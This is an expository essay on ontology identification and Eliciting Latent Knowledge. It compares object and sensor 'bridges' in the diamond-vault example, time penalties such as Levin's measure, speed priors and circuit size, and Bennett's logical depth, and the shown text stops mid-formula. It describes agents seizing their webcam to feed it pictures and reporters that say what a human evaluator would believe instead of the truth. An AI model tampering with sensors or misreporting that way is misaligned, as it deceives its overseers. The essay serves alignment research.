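# Time penalties and shallow proxies: choosing what a world model's concepts refer to when the valued concept is costly to compute

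## World models, valued concepts and the bridges between them

An agent that plans uses a model of its surroundings and a goal, and the two need not share a vocabulary. People state goals in terms of everyday things such as diamonds, houses and other people, while a system that learned its model from data may represent the same surroundings as atoms, fields, or quantities that nobody has named. AI alignment researchers call the problem of finding a goal's objects inside such a model "ontology identification", where "ontology" means the set of things a model represents. Many functions can connect the two vocabularies and agree on every case anyone can check, so something besides the evidence has to determine which one the agent uses. One proposal is to penalise functions for their running time. Critics object that this would favour stand-ins that are quick to compute, especially sensor readings,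 over objects that take long computations to identify.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard illustration. A building full of sensors and actuators protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record next. The system searches many such sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

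Suppose the predictor has a variable for each position in the room, whose value is whatever occupies that position. On a fine enough grid, this amounts to a model of particles. The system's *world model* consists of these variables, the laws by which they change, and the rule that turns light at the lens into pixels. Its *native ontology* is the set of variables it computes directly, before anyone translates them into human terms. None of these is a variable for the diamond. The *valued concept* is what the owner cares about, namely whether the diamond is on the pedestal, as distinct from any evidence of this, such as a picture.

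A *bridge*, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, is a function from states of the native ontology to values of the valued concept. If z is a state of the room as the model represents it, a bridge b returns b(z) = yes or b(z) = no. An *object bridge* computes its answer from the model's variables for the object itself, by going through the positions on the pedestal and checking whether they hold carbon in the arrangement of a diamond. A *sensor bridge* uses only the predicted footage. It has the form g(s(z)), where s(z) is the footage that follows from z and g is a function of pictures, so it gives the same answer for any two states that produce the same footage. "The picture shows a diamond" is a *proxy* for "the diamond is there", a quantity that agrees with the valued concept on the cases used for selection but can differ from it elsewhere.

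All this assumes that the model has internal state a bridge can read. The discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the vault report, raises the extreme case of a predictor that is one giant lookup table from inputs to predictions. Such a table would contain no intermediate state z for an object bridge to use. In the vault case, Christiano and colleagues also consider only questions with a plain answer, leaving out borderline ones such as whether a diamond ground to dust is still in the room. That restriction seems right here, since failing on the plain cases would already be a serious problem for a bridge.

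### Why the goal needs a bridge

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses diamond as a test goal because it can be defined precisely. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The task is to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. Human values are complicated, and that alone might explain a failure to program them. A goal this simple separates that difficulty from any others, because if nobody can specify even a diamond maximiser, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole explanation.

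Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI alignment, divides what remains into an unknown substrate and an unknown representation. The substrate is unknown if physics is unfinished, since a definition in terms of protons depends on quarks, and perhaps on something beneath quarks. The representation is unknown if the programmers understand diamonds but cannot tell how the agent's model encodes them. The vault has this second problem. According to the entry, it will probably also arise first in practice, because a system will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

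AIXI shows how bad an unknown representation can be. It is a mathematical idealisation of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs predicted sensor data. The programmers know what those outputs mean because they have the same format as the data from the webcam. They do not know what anything else in the program means, even if it contains an atom-by-atom simulation of the world. They can therefore only write goals that are functions of the sensor data. They could ask for pictures of diamonds, but an agent with that goal can satisfy it by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures.

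Fixing the representation in advance does not help much. In an example from Arbital, programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics allow only hypotheses that describe the world as classical atoms. A simple routine can then measure the diamond in any world the agent considers by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When experiments later reveal quantum effects, the simplest permitted hypothesis is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The routine now counts diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, so the goal no longer includes the diamonds the programmers wanted.

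A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. The diamond goal is so easy to define that it tempts people to write a world model by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which the commenter thinks nobody would do with a realistic goal. Whatever mechanism first taught the system what a word refers to could do so again after the model changes. The commenter does grant that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world. This is a convincing objection to hand-written definitions, but it moves the difficulty to the learning mechanism, which has to arrive at one bridge out of many from examples.

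### Translating a utility function

Another route starts from a model in which the goal is already well defined and carries the goal over to a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, worked this out for small models with finitely many hidden states. Suppose the programmers have defined a utility function U on the states of the old model, O₀, and the new model is O₁. De Blanc constructs a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and evaluates the new states by U∘φ, which translates each state back into the old model's terms and then applies U. The map is stochastic, so a new state may correspond to a probability distribution over old ones.

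The result depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc pairs φ with a second map in the opposite direction and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state of O₁ into O₀, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as O₁ gives directly. The two models' predictions about sensor readings should also match. He measures the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), adds them up, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

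His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). It then learns the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search mapped each end square of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and divided the middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Composing U with this map gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still go to the right end, which agrees with common sense.

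De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and intractable for large models. A further limit matters more for the vault, because the example shows that a goal can survive a change of model but not whether the translated goal follows the object or the sensor reading. The agent in the corridor can sense whether it is at the right end, and its sensor never errs, so a goal about the reading would send it to the same square as a goal about its position. De Blanc does discuss goals defined on sensor readings, which avoid the translation problem because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. He rejects them, arguing that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want, and that the agent may manipulate it.

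Later work keeps the idea of a map between ontologies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) greatly narrows the candidates by defining a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns the features of one ontology exactly into those of another. Such a map may not exist, because two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a condition under which a map must exist. Suppose two agents' models make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, and each model has a variable that accounts for all the dependence between those parts. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second agent's model, if and only if the first variable can also be recovered from either part alone. Their standard example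 is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be recovered from any large chunk of the gas and given which the chunks are independent.

This is partly encouraging for the vault, because two cameras trained on the pedestal would usually each reveal whether the diamond is there. But the theorem measures error as an average over cases, which rare tampering hardly affects. The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists, without limiting how long it is to write down or how long it takes to compute.

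### Rival bridges, same answers

Suppose the owner's engineers try to learn the bridge from examples. They run the vault through episodes they understand, label each one by whether the diamond stayed on the pedestal, and look for a function of z that reproduces the labels.

| Episode | Diamond on pedestal? | Footage shows | Object bridge | Sensor bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | yes | diamond | yes | yes |
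| Thief stopped at the door | yes | diamond | yes | yes |
| Thief takes the diamond | no | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Owner removes it for cleaning | no | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Thief hides a screen in front of the lens, then takes the diamond | no | diamond | no | yes |

In the first four episodes the camera works properly and the two columns of answers are identical, so both bridges get the same score under any measure that depends only on answers. Their answers differ only in the last episode, which is the kind the owner built the vault to prevent.

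Adding episodes with tampering to the data would rule out some sensor bridges, but not all. A photograph taped crookedly over the lens would rule out a bridge that merely looks for a diamond-shaped patch. It would not rule out a human simulator, the literature's name for a sensor bridge that judges the footage as a careful person would. Well-hidden tampering, as in the last row, is harder to label correctly, because the labelers watch the same footage. They would write "yes" for that episode, and the sensor bridge would then fit the data better than the object bridge.

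Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted operator stage hidden thefts and label them truthfully. This catches a bridge that imitates an ordinary observer. But a sensor bridge that is better at inference could learn to detect every trick a human operator might think of, and still fail when the system tampers with the camera through a physical effect that no person understands.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result of this kind about an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that marks the answers. One of their examples is an agent trained to say whether code is correct, with labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer will say" are equally good policies until the agent meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer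 to notice. The theorem covers training methods that do not distinguish between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on those distributions but would make some on others, such a method may produce an agent that reports the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts in the environment will report the evaluator's best guess instead of its own.

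Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so the ambiguity can arise without a gap between vocabularies, and a gap can hardly reduce it. But for error-free training, the theorem shows only that the bad outcome *may* occur. It also covers only indifferent methods, which excludes any method that favors some bridges over others that fit the data equally well.

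### Description length as a tie-breaker

The traditional preference is for simplicity, usually measured by a bridge's *description length*, the number of bits in the program that computes it. (The length of the shortest program that produces a given output is the output's Kolmogorov complexity.) A common rule gives a program of length L a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A variant of the object bridge might give the same answers except on one particular afternoon next year, when it reverses them. Both bridges fit all the data so far, but if the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, the variant gets about a millionth of the object bridge's weight. Description length works well against gerrymandered rivals like this one, of which there are infinitely many.

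It is much less clear that a preference for simplicity favours objects over sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues were at first somewhat optimistic, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while an object bridge needs only the definitions of a few concepts. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of a human simulator depends on the person it imitates, so it stays about the same as the predictor becomes more elaborate, but an object bridge may have to grow with the predictor. If the model works with rigid bodies, the translation to "diamond" is short. If it works with molecules, then atoms, then fields, each layer may lengthen the translation, until the object bridge is longer than the human simulator. They admit that this particular series could not go on forever, because the physical world is finitely complex, but they expect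 other mismatches between a model's abstractions and a person's to have the same effect. A comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* also points out that a strong demand for simplicity can rule out the bridge one wants.

Kelly (2005), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, raises an older doubt about the whole procedure. He asks how a fixed bias towards simplicity could help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and judges the textbook answers wishful, circular or irrelevant. He defends Ockham's razor on the grounds that it minimises changes of mind on the way to the truth. This defence supports using the razor to choose among parametrised models, but not to infer arbitrary computable functions. A bridge from particles to diamonds looks more like an arbitrary computable function.

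Description length also does not measure running time, and a program of a few hundred bits can run for longer than anyone could wait. After the counterexample to simplicity, Christiano and colleagues turned to penalising a bridge's computation. They hoped that a human simulator would have to infer an answer from the footage each time, while an object bridge could look up what the predictor had already computed.

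## How running time is charged in the choice of a bridge

A penalty on running time is one term in a rule that also covers accuracy and length. The usual way to combine the three is to express each of them in bits and add:

score(b) = misfit of b to the labels + length of b's program + charge for b's running time

The bridge with the lowest score is chosen. The misfit is the number of bits needed to recover the true labels from the bridge's answers. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the standard conversion: if a model assigns probability p to an outcome, the outcome takes roughly log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Suppose the vault's engineers treat each of a bridge's answers as 99 percent reliable. A label that agrees with the bridge then adds about 0.015 bits to the score, and a label that contradicts it adds about 6.6. Wherever the camera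 works, the object bridge and the sensor bridge have equal misfits, so only length and running time can make their scores differ.

Because running time is measured in steps, while misfit and length are measured in bits, any time penalty needs a rate for converting steps to bits. The proposals differ mostly in that rate.

### Reasons for charging time

One reason to penalize running time is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for its output, we would have to know that no shorter program will ever produce that output, and some shorter programs keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. A time limit makes the problem finite, because we can run every shorter program up to the limit and check its output. A second reason is that real agents have finite computers, and a bridge is useless to them if its answer arrives after the decision.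 A third is that Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs by length alone, gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, as Schmidhuber (2002) complains in *The Speed Prior*.

These reasons do not all support the same penalty. Even a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ steps would make the problem computable. The agent's finite computer is a reason to limit bridges to those the agent has time to run, but not to prefer a bridge that takes a millisecond to one that takes a second if both finish in time.

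A graded preference for speed needs a further assumption, and Schmidhuber supplies one in *The New AI* (2003). He assumes that a machine generates the observed data deterministically, and that such a machine probably has limited resources. He postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. This is a claim about the world, and physics poses a problem for it. The equations of quantum mechanics are compact but notoriously hard to simulate, and there is no sign that physical processes follow the shortcuts physicists use to approximate them. But brains and other things that evolved under pressure to save energy may well take little computation to simulate at the level where people describe them.

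The postulate is about the process that generates observations, so even if it is true, it would not imply that the right bridge is fast.

### Charging for the logarithm of time

Leonid Levin's measure, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. For an output x,

Kt(x) = min over programs p that produce x of ( |p| + log₂ t(p) ),

where |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the time costs one bit. A tenfold slowdown costs log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, whether it is from ten steps to a hundred or from a year to a decade.

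The logarithm comes from a way of searching for programs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the method, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length |p| up to i for at most 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program finishes in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t(p) is at most i. For example, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps first finishes in phase 30, and so does a 10-bit program that takes about a million. The first thirty phases together take about 62 billion steps, and each further phase roughly doubles the total. Adding one bit to a program's length delays its discovery as much as doubling its running time does, so both carry the same penalty.

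Schmidhuber turned this idea into a *speed prior*, a probability distribution that gives less weight to data that takes longer to compute. He had defined it earlier, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. The prior is easiest to understand through a machine that tosses coins. The machine starts with a small allowance of time. When the time runs out, it tosses a coin, doubling the allowance on heads and stopping on tails. When it needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin to set the bit and halves the allowance. The probability of some data is the chance that the machine's output begins with that data.

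Each doubling of time therefore requires one lucky toss, as in Levin's measure, but each bit of program requires two: one to set the bit and one to restore the halved allowance. Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a program's weight in Schmidhuber's speed prior is 2^(−2|p|)/t(p). They propose a variant with weight 2^(−|p|)/t(p), which matches Levin's measure directly. Under either prior, a tenfold slowdown carries a penalty of 3.3 bits. Under Schmidhuber's, a program can offset that penalty by being only 1.7 bits shorter, because each bit of length counts twice. Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalizes slowness less relative to length than the variant does.

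A logarithmic penalty on running time hardly harms prediction. Filan and colleagues consider a sequence of n symbols from a deterministic source that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n. A predictor based on either Schmidhuber's prior or their variant makes at most on the order of log n errors. If the source is random, a predictor based on their variant loses at most on the order of √(n log n) more than one that knows the source. They leave the random case open for Schmidhuber's prior.

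### Linear charges and hard caps

A linear time penalty adds λt to the score, where t is the number of steps and λ is the penalty per step. The same tenfold slowdown therefore adds more to the score of a program that is already slow. At one bit per thousand steps, going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds 9 bits, while going from a million to ten million adds 9,000. A program would have to be 9,000 bits shorter to make up for the second slowdown, so at that scale the time term determines the choice almost entirely.

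Complexity theorists use a measure called KT, introduced by Eric Allender, that penalizes running time linearly. A string's KT is the smallest sum of length and running time for a program that returns any single bit of the string when given the bit's position. An agent would use a bridge in a fairly similar way, since it asks about one state at a time and doesn't need a list of answers for all possible states.

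A hard cap rules out programs that run longer than a set limit and applies no time penalty below it, so a tenfold slowdown matters only if it takes a program over the limit. The corresponding version of Kolmogorov complexity, which Goldberg and colleagues write as Kᵗ, is the length of the shortest program that produces the output within t steps. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a hard cap in a complete selection rule. Among programs that run within the time limit, it selects the one that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. At the minimum, the first term measures the structure that an observer with that much computing power can find in the data, and the second measures what still looks random to that observer.

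A cap has the drawback that someone must choose it beforehand. Filan and colleagues note this problem in an earlier prediction method of Vovk's, which works only for sources within limits chosen at the start. Their own prior needs no such choice, because it penalizes slower sources with extra bits instead of excluding them.

### Counting gates

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. Its *size* is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its *depth* is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures the time if all the gates can operate in parallel.

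Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose a prior that favours small circuits. It avoids the problem of programs that never stop, because one can always evaluate a circuit in time proportional to its number of gates. It also penalises slow programs indirectly. A circuit has no loops, so turning a program into a circuit means writing out every repetition, and a short program that runs for a long time can become a very large circuit. By a standard theorem, a program that takes t steps has a circuit of size at most on the order of t². A tenfold slowdown raises this bound a hundredfold, although the smallest circuit for the same function may be far smaller.

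Circuit size is also a kind of description length, because it takes bits to specify how the gates connect. Wyeth and Sturtivant's bound on the number of circuits implies that specifying a circuit on 20 inputs takes at most about 17,000 bits for 1,000 gates and 237,000 bits for 10,000 gates. Charging for gates therefore resembles a linear charge much more than a logarithmic one. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a similar result, a theorem of Allender and colleagues that KT and circuit size are each bounded by a polynomial in the other, apart from a small correction for the number of inputs.

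The table compares the charges. The last two rows assume that each step becomes one gate.

| Charge | Cost of going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Cost of going from 1 million to 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Levin: length + log₂ of time | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 3.3 bits, worth 1.7 bits of program | 3.3 bits, worth 1.7 bits of program |
| Linear, one bit per 1,000 steps | 9 bits | 9,000 bits |
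| Hard cap at 1 million steps | nothing | ruled out |
| Circuit size | 9,000 gates | 9 million gates |
| Circuit depth | up to 9,000 layers, fewer if gates work in parallel | up to 9 million layers, fewer if gates work in parallel |

All these figures depend on the type of machine. The review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives the textbook example of checking whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. For a string of N symbols, the best one-tape Turing machine takes time proportional to N log N, while a two-tape machine takes time proportional to N. If N is a million and the constant factors are similar, the one-tape machine takes about 20 times as long. This adds 4.3 bits under a logarithmic penalty, but about 19,000 bits under a linear penalty of one bit per thousand steps. A linear rule could therefore select a different bridge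 just because the engineers assumed a different machine.

### Average and worst cases

A bridge may take longer on some states than on others, so "its running time" could mean the average over the training episodes or the maximum over all inputs. Suppose a bridge takes 1,000 steps on each of 999 episodes and its maximum, a million steps, on the last one. Its average is about 2,000 steps, so Levin's time penalty would be 11 bits using the average and 20 using the maximum.

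In *Deception I ain't got time for that*, Paul Colognese argues for penalizing average running time, because a penalty on the maximum doesn't discourage unnecessary work on easy inputs. A program that needs a million steps for its hardest case could take a million on every other case without increasing its penalty. But a penalty on the average barely discourages work that is rarely done. A bridge that reads the footage on ordinary nights and examines the atoms only when something looks wrong would have a low average, even if the examination were very slow. The average also depends on which episodes the engineers happened to include.

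The distinction disappears for circuits, because every gate operates on every input and the work is always the same. The same is true of an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations per input. Training changes the network's weights but not its running time, so a time penalty has no effect unless the builders also vary the network's size or let it stop early. It is also ambiguous which of the predictor's own computations count towards a bridge's time, and a later section discusses this.

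### Running a bridge and finding one

These time penalties apply only to running a bridge that has already been found. Finding the bridge with the lowest score is a separate and usually much harder problem. The search in phases would not reach a 200-bit program until phase 200 or later, after more steps than any computer could perform.

A much better method probably doesn't exist either. Goldberg and colleagues discuss the problem of deciding whether a string has a program of at most s bits that produces it within t steps. If secure one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can solve this problem. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. In the version closest to the engineers' task, we are given a list of inputs with their correct outputs and must decide whether any circuit with at most s gates agrees with the whole list.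 The engineers must also produce the circuit.

Filan and colleagues show that the speed priors are also hard to compute. Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and theirs takes doubly exponential time. Neither can even be approximated in polynomial time, because a method that did so could be used to construct a sequence in which every symbol is the one to which the method gives the lower probability. That sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the prior should predict it with few errors, but the prior would get every symbol wrong.

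Engineers can therefore only approximate the selection rule, for instance by adding a term for network size, depth or average activity to the training loss. The resulting bridge may be neither the fastest nor the shortest. If a bridge itself searches for an algorithm, the fastest search tends to turn up algorithms that are easy to find, which are probably simple but not necessarily fast. Selecting bridges for speed could then favour simplicity in the algorithms they find.

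### Lookup tables, colliding spheres and the balance

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both for and against speed priors, and the 2022 review summarises his arguments. His general objections are about how well fast programs generalise, whatever the task.

If the time penalty is heavy enough, it favours a lookup table that stores the training answers. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled episodes and 20 bits are enough to tell them apart. A table needs about 21 bits per episode, or 21,000 in all, and might return an answer in 20 steps. Suppose also that a general rule needs only 500 bits but takes a million steps. Under Levin's penalty, the rule scores 520 and the table about 21,000, and the lower score wins. The engineers would have to multiply the time penalty by about 1,300 before the table won. With a linear penalty of one bit per thousand steps, the rule scores 1,500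 and still wins, but at one bit per ten steps it scores 100,500 and loses. A steep time penalty can therefore favour memorising, and with a linear penalty it is not obvious in advance how steep is too steep.

A commenter replied to Hubinger that circuits behave differently. A circuit that looks up one of n entries has a depth of about log n, while the function that returns the last bit of its input has constant depth. For that function the lookup table is slower than the real rule, so even an extreme penalty on depth would not select the table. Hubinger answered that the functions people care about are presumably deeper than log n. That seems right for identifying diamonds from particles, but it makes the objection depend on the function. A penalty on size counts heavily against memorising from the start, since Wyeth and Sturtivant's construction uses up to two gates per bit of input for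 every stored entry, or up to 40,000 gates for 1,000 entries of 20 bits.

The same commenter suggested adding a time penalty for wires too, since signals take time to travel. In three dimensions, the volume a signal can reach grows with the cube of the time, so reading one entry out of a billion takes on the order of a thousand time steps, though the circuit's depth would be only about 30. This penalty would discourage very large tables even if speed were the only criterion.

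Hubinger's main example of poor generalisation is a model of perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions, because restricting the check takes extra code. A faster program checks only neighbours, and it fails once the spheres start to mix. As training data, the vault's first four episodes have the same weakness, because the camera works in all of them.

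How serious this is again depends on the time penalty. 1,000 spheres form 499,500 pairs, but only 5,000 pairs of neighbours if each sphere has ten. Under Levin's penalty, checking a hundredth of the pairs saves 6.6 bits, and almost any way of writing the restriction would take more than that, so the general program should still score better. Under a linear penalty, the restriction saves nearly half a million checks at every moment of the simulation, and the local program probably scores better. Hubinger's own reply is that penalising circuit size should at least produce a model that generalises to new positions within a neighbourhood, and that training data with enough mixing would teach the full rule. He adds that the exact simplicity prior is impossible to use, so the fair comparison is with methods people can run.

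He also draws on *double descent*, a pattern in which the test performance of neural networks first improves with size, then gets worse around the smallest size that fits the training data exactly, and then improves again. Choosing the smallest network that fits would mean choosing the size where test performance is worst. But size is a doubtful measure of speed here because, as another commenter pointed out, the experiments vary a network's width, which barely changes how long a parallel computer takes to run it. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth also perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might do little harm.

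The last difficulty is that someone has to set the balance between speed and length by hand. Showing that some balance selects good bridges is not much use if nobody knows how to find it. Programs can't be weighted by time alone, because infinitely many of them can stop within the same number of steps, since one can always append code that never runs, and the weights would not add up to a finite total. Circuit size avoids this problem because there are only finitely many circuits of each size, and the number of gates already includes a measure of length. The commenter who raised the point about width objected that this makes it odd to call circuit size a speed prior. Hubinger considers circuit size the best way to avoid setting the balance by hand, but grants that there is no clear reason why its built-in balance should select the right bridge.

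## Logical depth: short descriptions that take long to run

A time penalty matters most when the shortest program for a valued concept is slow and all the quick ones are long. Kolmogorov noticed such cases in the 1960s, in the paper that introduced Kolmogorov complexity. According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020), he remarked there that some objects have very short programs that finish only after a "thoroughly unreal duration". He planned to study them but published nothing more on the subject. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, took it up in the 1980s and introduced a measure he called *logical depth*.

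### Bennett's definition

The obvious measure is the running time of an object's shortest program. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey, quotes this as the first of several tentative definitions in Bennett's 1988 paper. The trouble with it is that the shortest program may be shortest by a single bit, while the next one runs a billion times faster. An object's depth would then depend on an accident of the programming language. Bennett therefore added a tolerance s, the *significance level*. His final definition is

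D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p\*| < s },

where U is a universal computer, T(p) is the running time of program p, and p\* is the shortest program that outputs p itself. A program qualifies if it is impossible to compress it by s bits or more. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that qualifies.

If D_s(x) = d, then every program that produces x in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than its own shortest description. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, calls these extra bits "ad-hoc assumptions". He treats programs as hypotheses about how an object came about, and prefers the most economical one even if it takes many steps to produce the object. At s = 20, each of the faster programs has at most about a millionth of the weight of its own compressed form. Depth is defined using a preference for short programs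 that ignores running time, so it is useful for showing what a time penalty changes.

A common variant admits any program at most s bits longer than the shortest program for x. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) uses it alongside a version based on probability. The variant is easier to remember than Bennett's final definition, but it excludes some programs that his admits. For example, a program that contains a thousand coin tosses may be impossible to compress and still be a thousand bits longer than the shortest program for its output. Bennett had tried the variant and dropped it because it ignores how many programs there are. Together, 1,024 programs that are each ten bits longer than the shortest one have the same weight as the shortest one.

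Even with this tolerance, a string's depth can depend heavily on the choice of s. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, prove that for some sequences of ever longer strings, raising s by a single bit at the right place reduces the depth from a value that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length n to at most about n log n. It seems safer to think of depth as a curve that gives the running time for each value of s.

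### Coin tosses, zeros and a long search

Three strings of 1,000 bits serve as examples. The first records coin tosses, and the second is all zeros. The third is the numerically smallest 1,000-bit string that no program shorter than 1,000 bits outputs within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Such a string exists because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length and fewer programs shorter than 1,000 bits. A program can find it by running each of those programs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and crossing off their outputs. The lengths in the table are illustrative, since they depend on the machine.

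| String | Shortest description | Running time from it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 steps | long and shallow |
| All zeros | perhaps 50 bits | about 1,000 steps | short and shallow |
| Result of the search | perhaps 200 bits | more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps | short and deep |

Every string also has a print program, which contains the string and copies it out. For the coin tosses, the print program is about as short as any program that outputs them, so the string is shallow. For the result of the search, the print program is 800 bits longer than the shortest description. Under the variant definition, this string's depth therefore exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at any tolerance up to nearly 800 bits, then drops to the short time the print program takes to run.

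Logical depth differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett describes a string that alternates zeros with coin tosses, which has about half the complexity of a string of pure coin tosses of the same length but is just as shallow. A string of maximal complexity cannot be deep, because a program that simply prints it out is nearly the shortest one that produces it, and that program runs fast.

The search string is artificial, but Antunes, Matos and colleagues give a book on number theory as a more familiar example. Its theorems all follow from a few definitions, so its complexity is low, yet deriving them takes a very long time. A sender can transmit a short message and leave the receiver to work out the proofs, or transmit the whole book and save the receiver the work. Another natural candidate is a string whose i-th digit records whether the i-th formula of logic has a solution. Nobody has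 proved that this string is deep, and it would be shallow if someone found a fast method for solving such formulas.

### The slow growth law

Bennett's *slow growth law*, as he describes it in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), says that a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Depth can therefore serve as a sign of long computation.

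The reason is that programs can run one after another. Suppose program p outputs x in 10,000 steps and allows less than 20 bits of compression. Suppose also that a converter q of 300 bits turns x into y in 5,000 steps. Running p and then q gives y after about 15,000 steps. Adding q brings in at most 300 more bits that a better description might save, so the combined program allows less than about 320 bits of compression. In general,

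D_{s+|q|}(y) ≤ D_s(x) + t(q),

apart from small constants, where t(q) is the converter's running time. If the converter tosses coins, the same argument usually applies, because long records of coin tosses are almost always incompressible.

This also explains why Bennett asks whether a program is compressible and not just whether it is nearly the shortest for its output. Suppose x contains a million random bits that y doesn't need. The combined program is then about a million bits longer than the shortest program for y, so the variant definition would exclude it. According to *Algorithmic statistics*, Bennett chose his final definition because it appeared to give a stronger slow growth property.

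The law has a version for infinite sequences, and *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof of it. The standard example of a deep sequence is the list of answers to the halting problem, which records whether each program ever stops. By the law, if a procedure with a computable time limit can recover this list from another sequence, that sequence must also be deep.

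The law means that a short, fast bridge can produce deep output only from input that is already deep. If the vault's predictor has done a long computation and kept the result, a quick bridge can read that result. Otherwise, a quick bridge must already contain it.

### From strings to concepts

Bennett defined depth for objects such as strings, and the most direct way to extend it to concepts fails. In any one state of the room, the value of "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a single bit. A program that just prints "yes" or "no" is about as short and fast as a program can be, so each individual answer is shallow.

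The program has to work for many states. The depth of a concept relative to an ontology can then be the running time of the fastest program that

- computes the concept's value from z for every state z in some specified range, and
- is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does so.

This follows the variant definition, because engineers choose among bridges by comparing their lengths directly. The range matters a great deal, since a program for the vault's ordinary nights may be much simpler than one that also handles every possible theft.

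Conditional versions of depth already exist for strings. Bédard gives the universal computer an auxiliary string and asks how deep an object is for a machine that has it. He proves that the depth of a pair (x, y) is the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y for a machine that has x. If x is a state of the room and y is a list of facts about it, this separates the depth of the state from the depth of the facts given the state, which are easy to confuse. For example, a diamond's atoms may be the result of a billion years of geology, while the program that finds the diamond among them is short and quick.

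However, Bédard's result holds on a scale that converts each running time into, roughly, the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before stopping. Very short programs can run for immensely long times, so a second and a century both fall near the bottom of this scale, but a time penalty has to distinguish them.

A more useful measure for choosing bridges comes from Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, who measure depth as a difference between two kinds of Kolmogorov complexity. The basic version is

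depth^t(x) = Kᵗ(x) − K(x),

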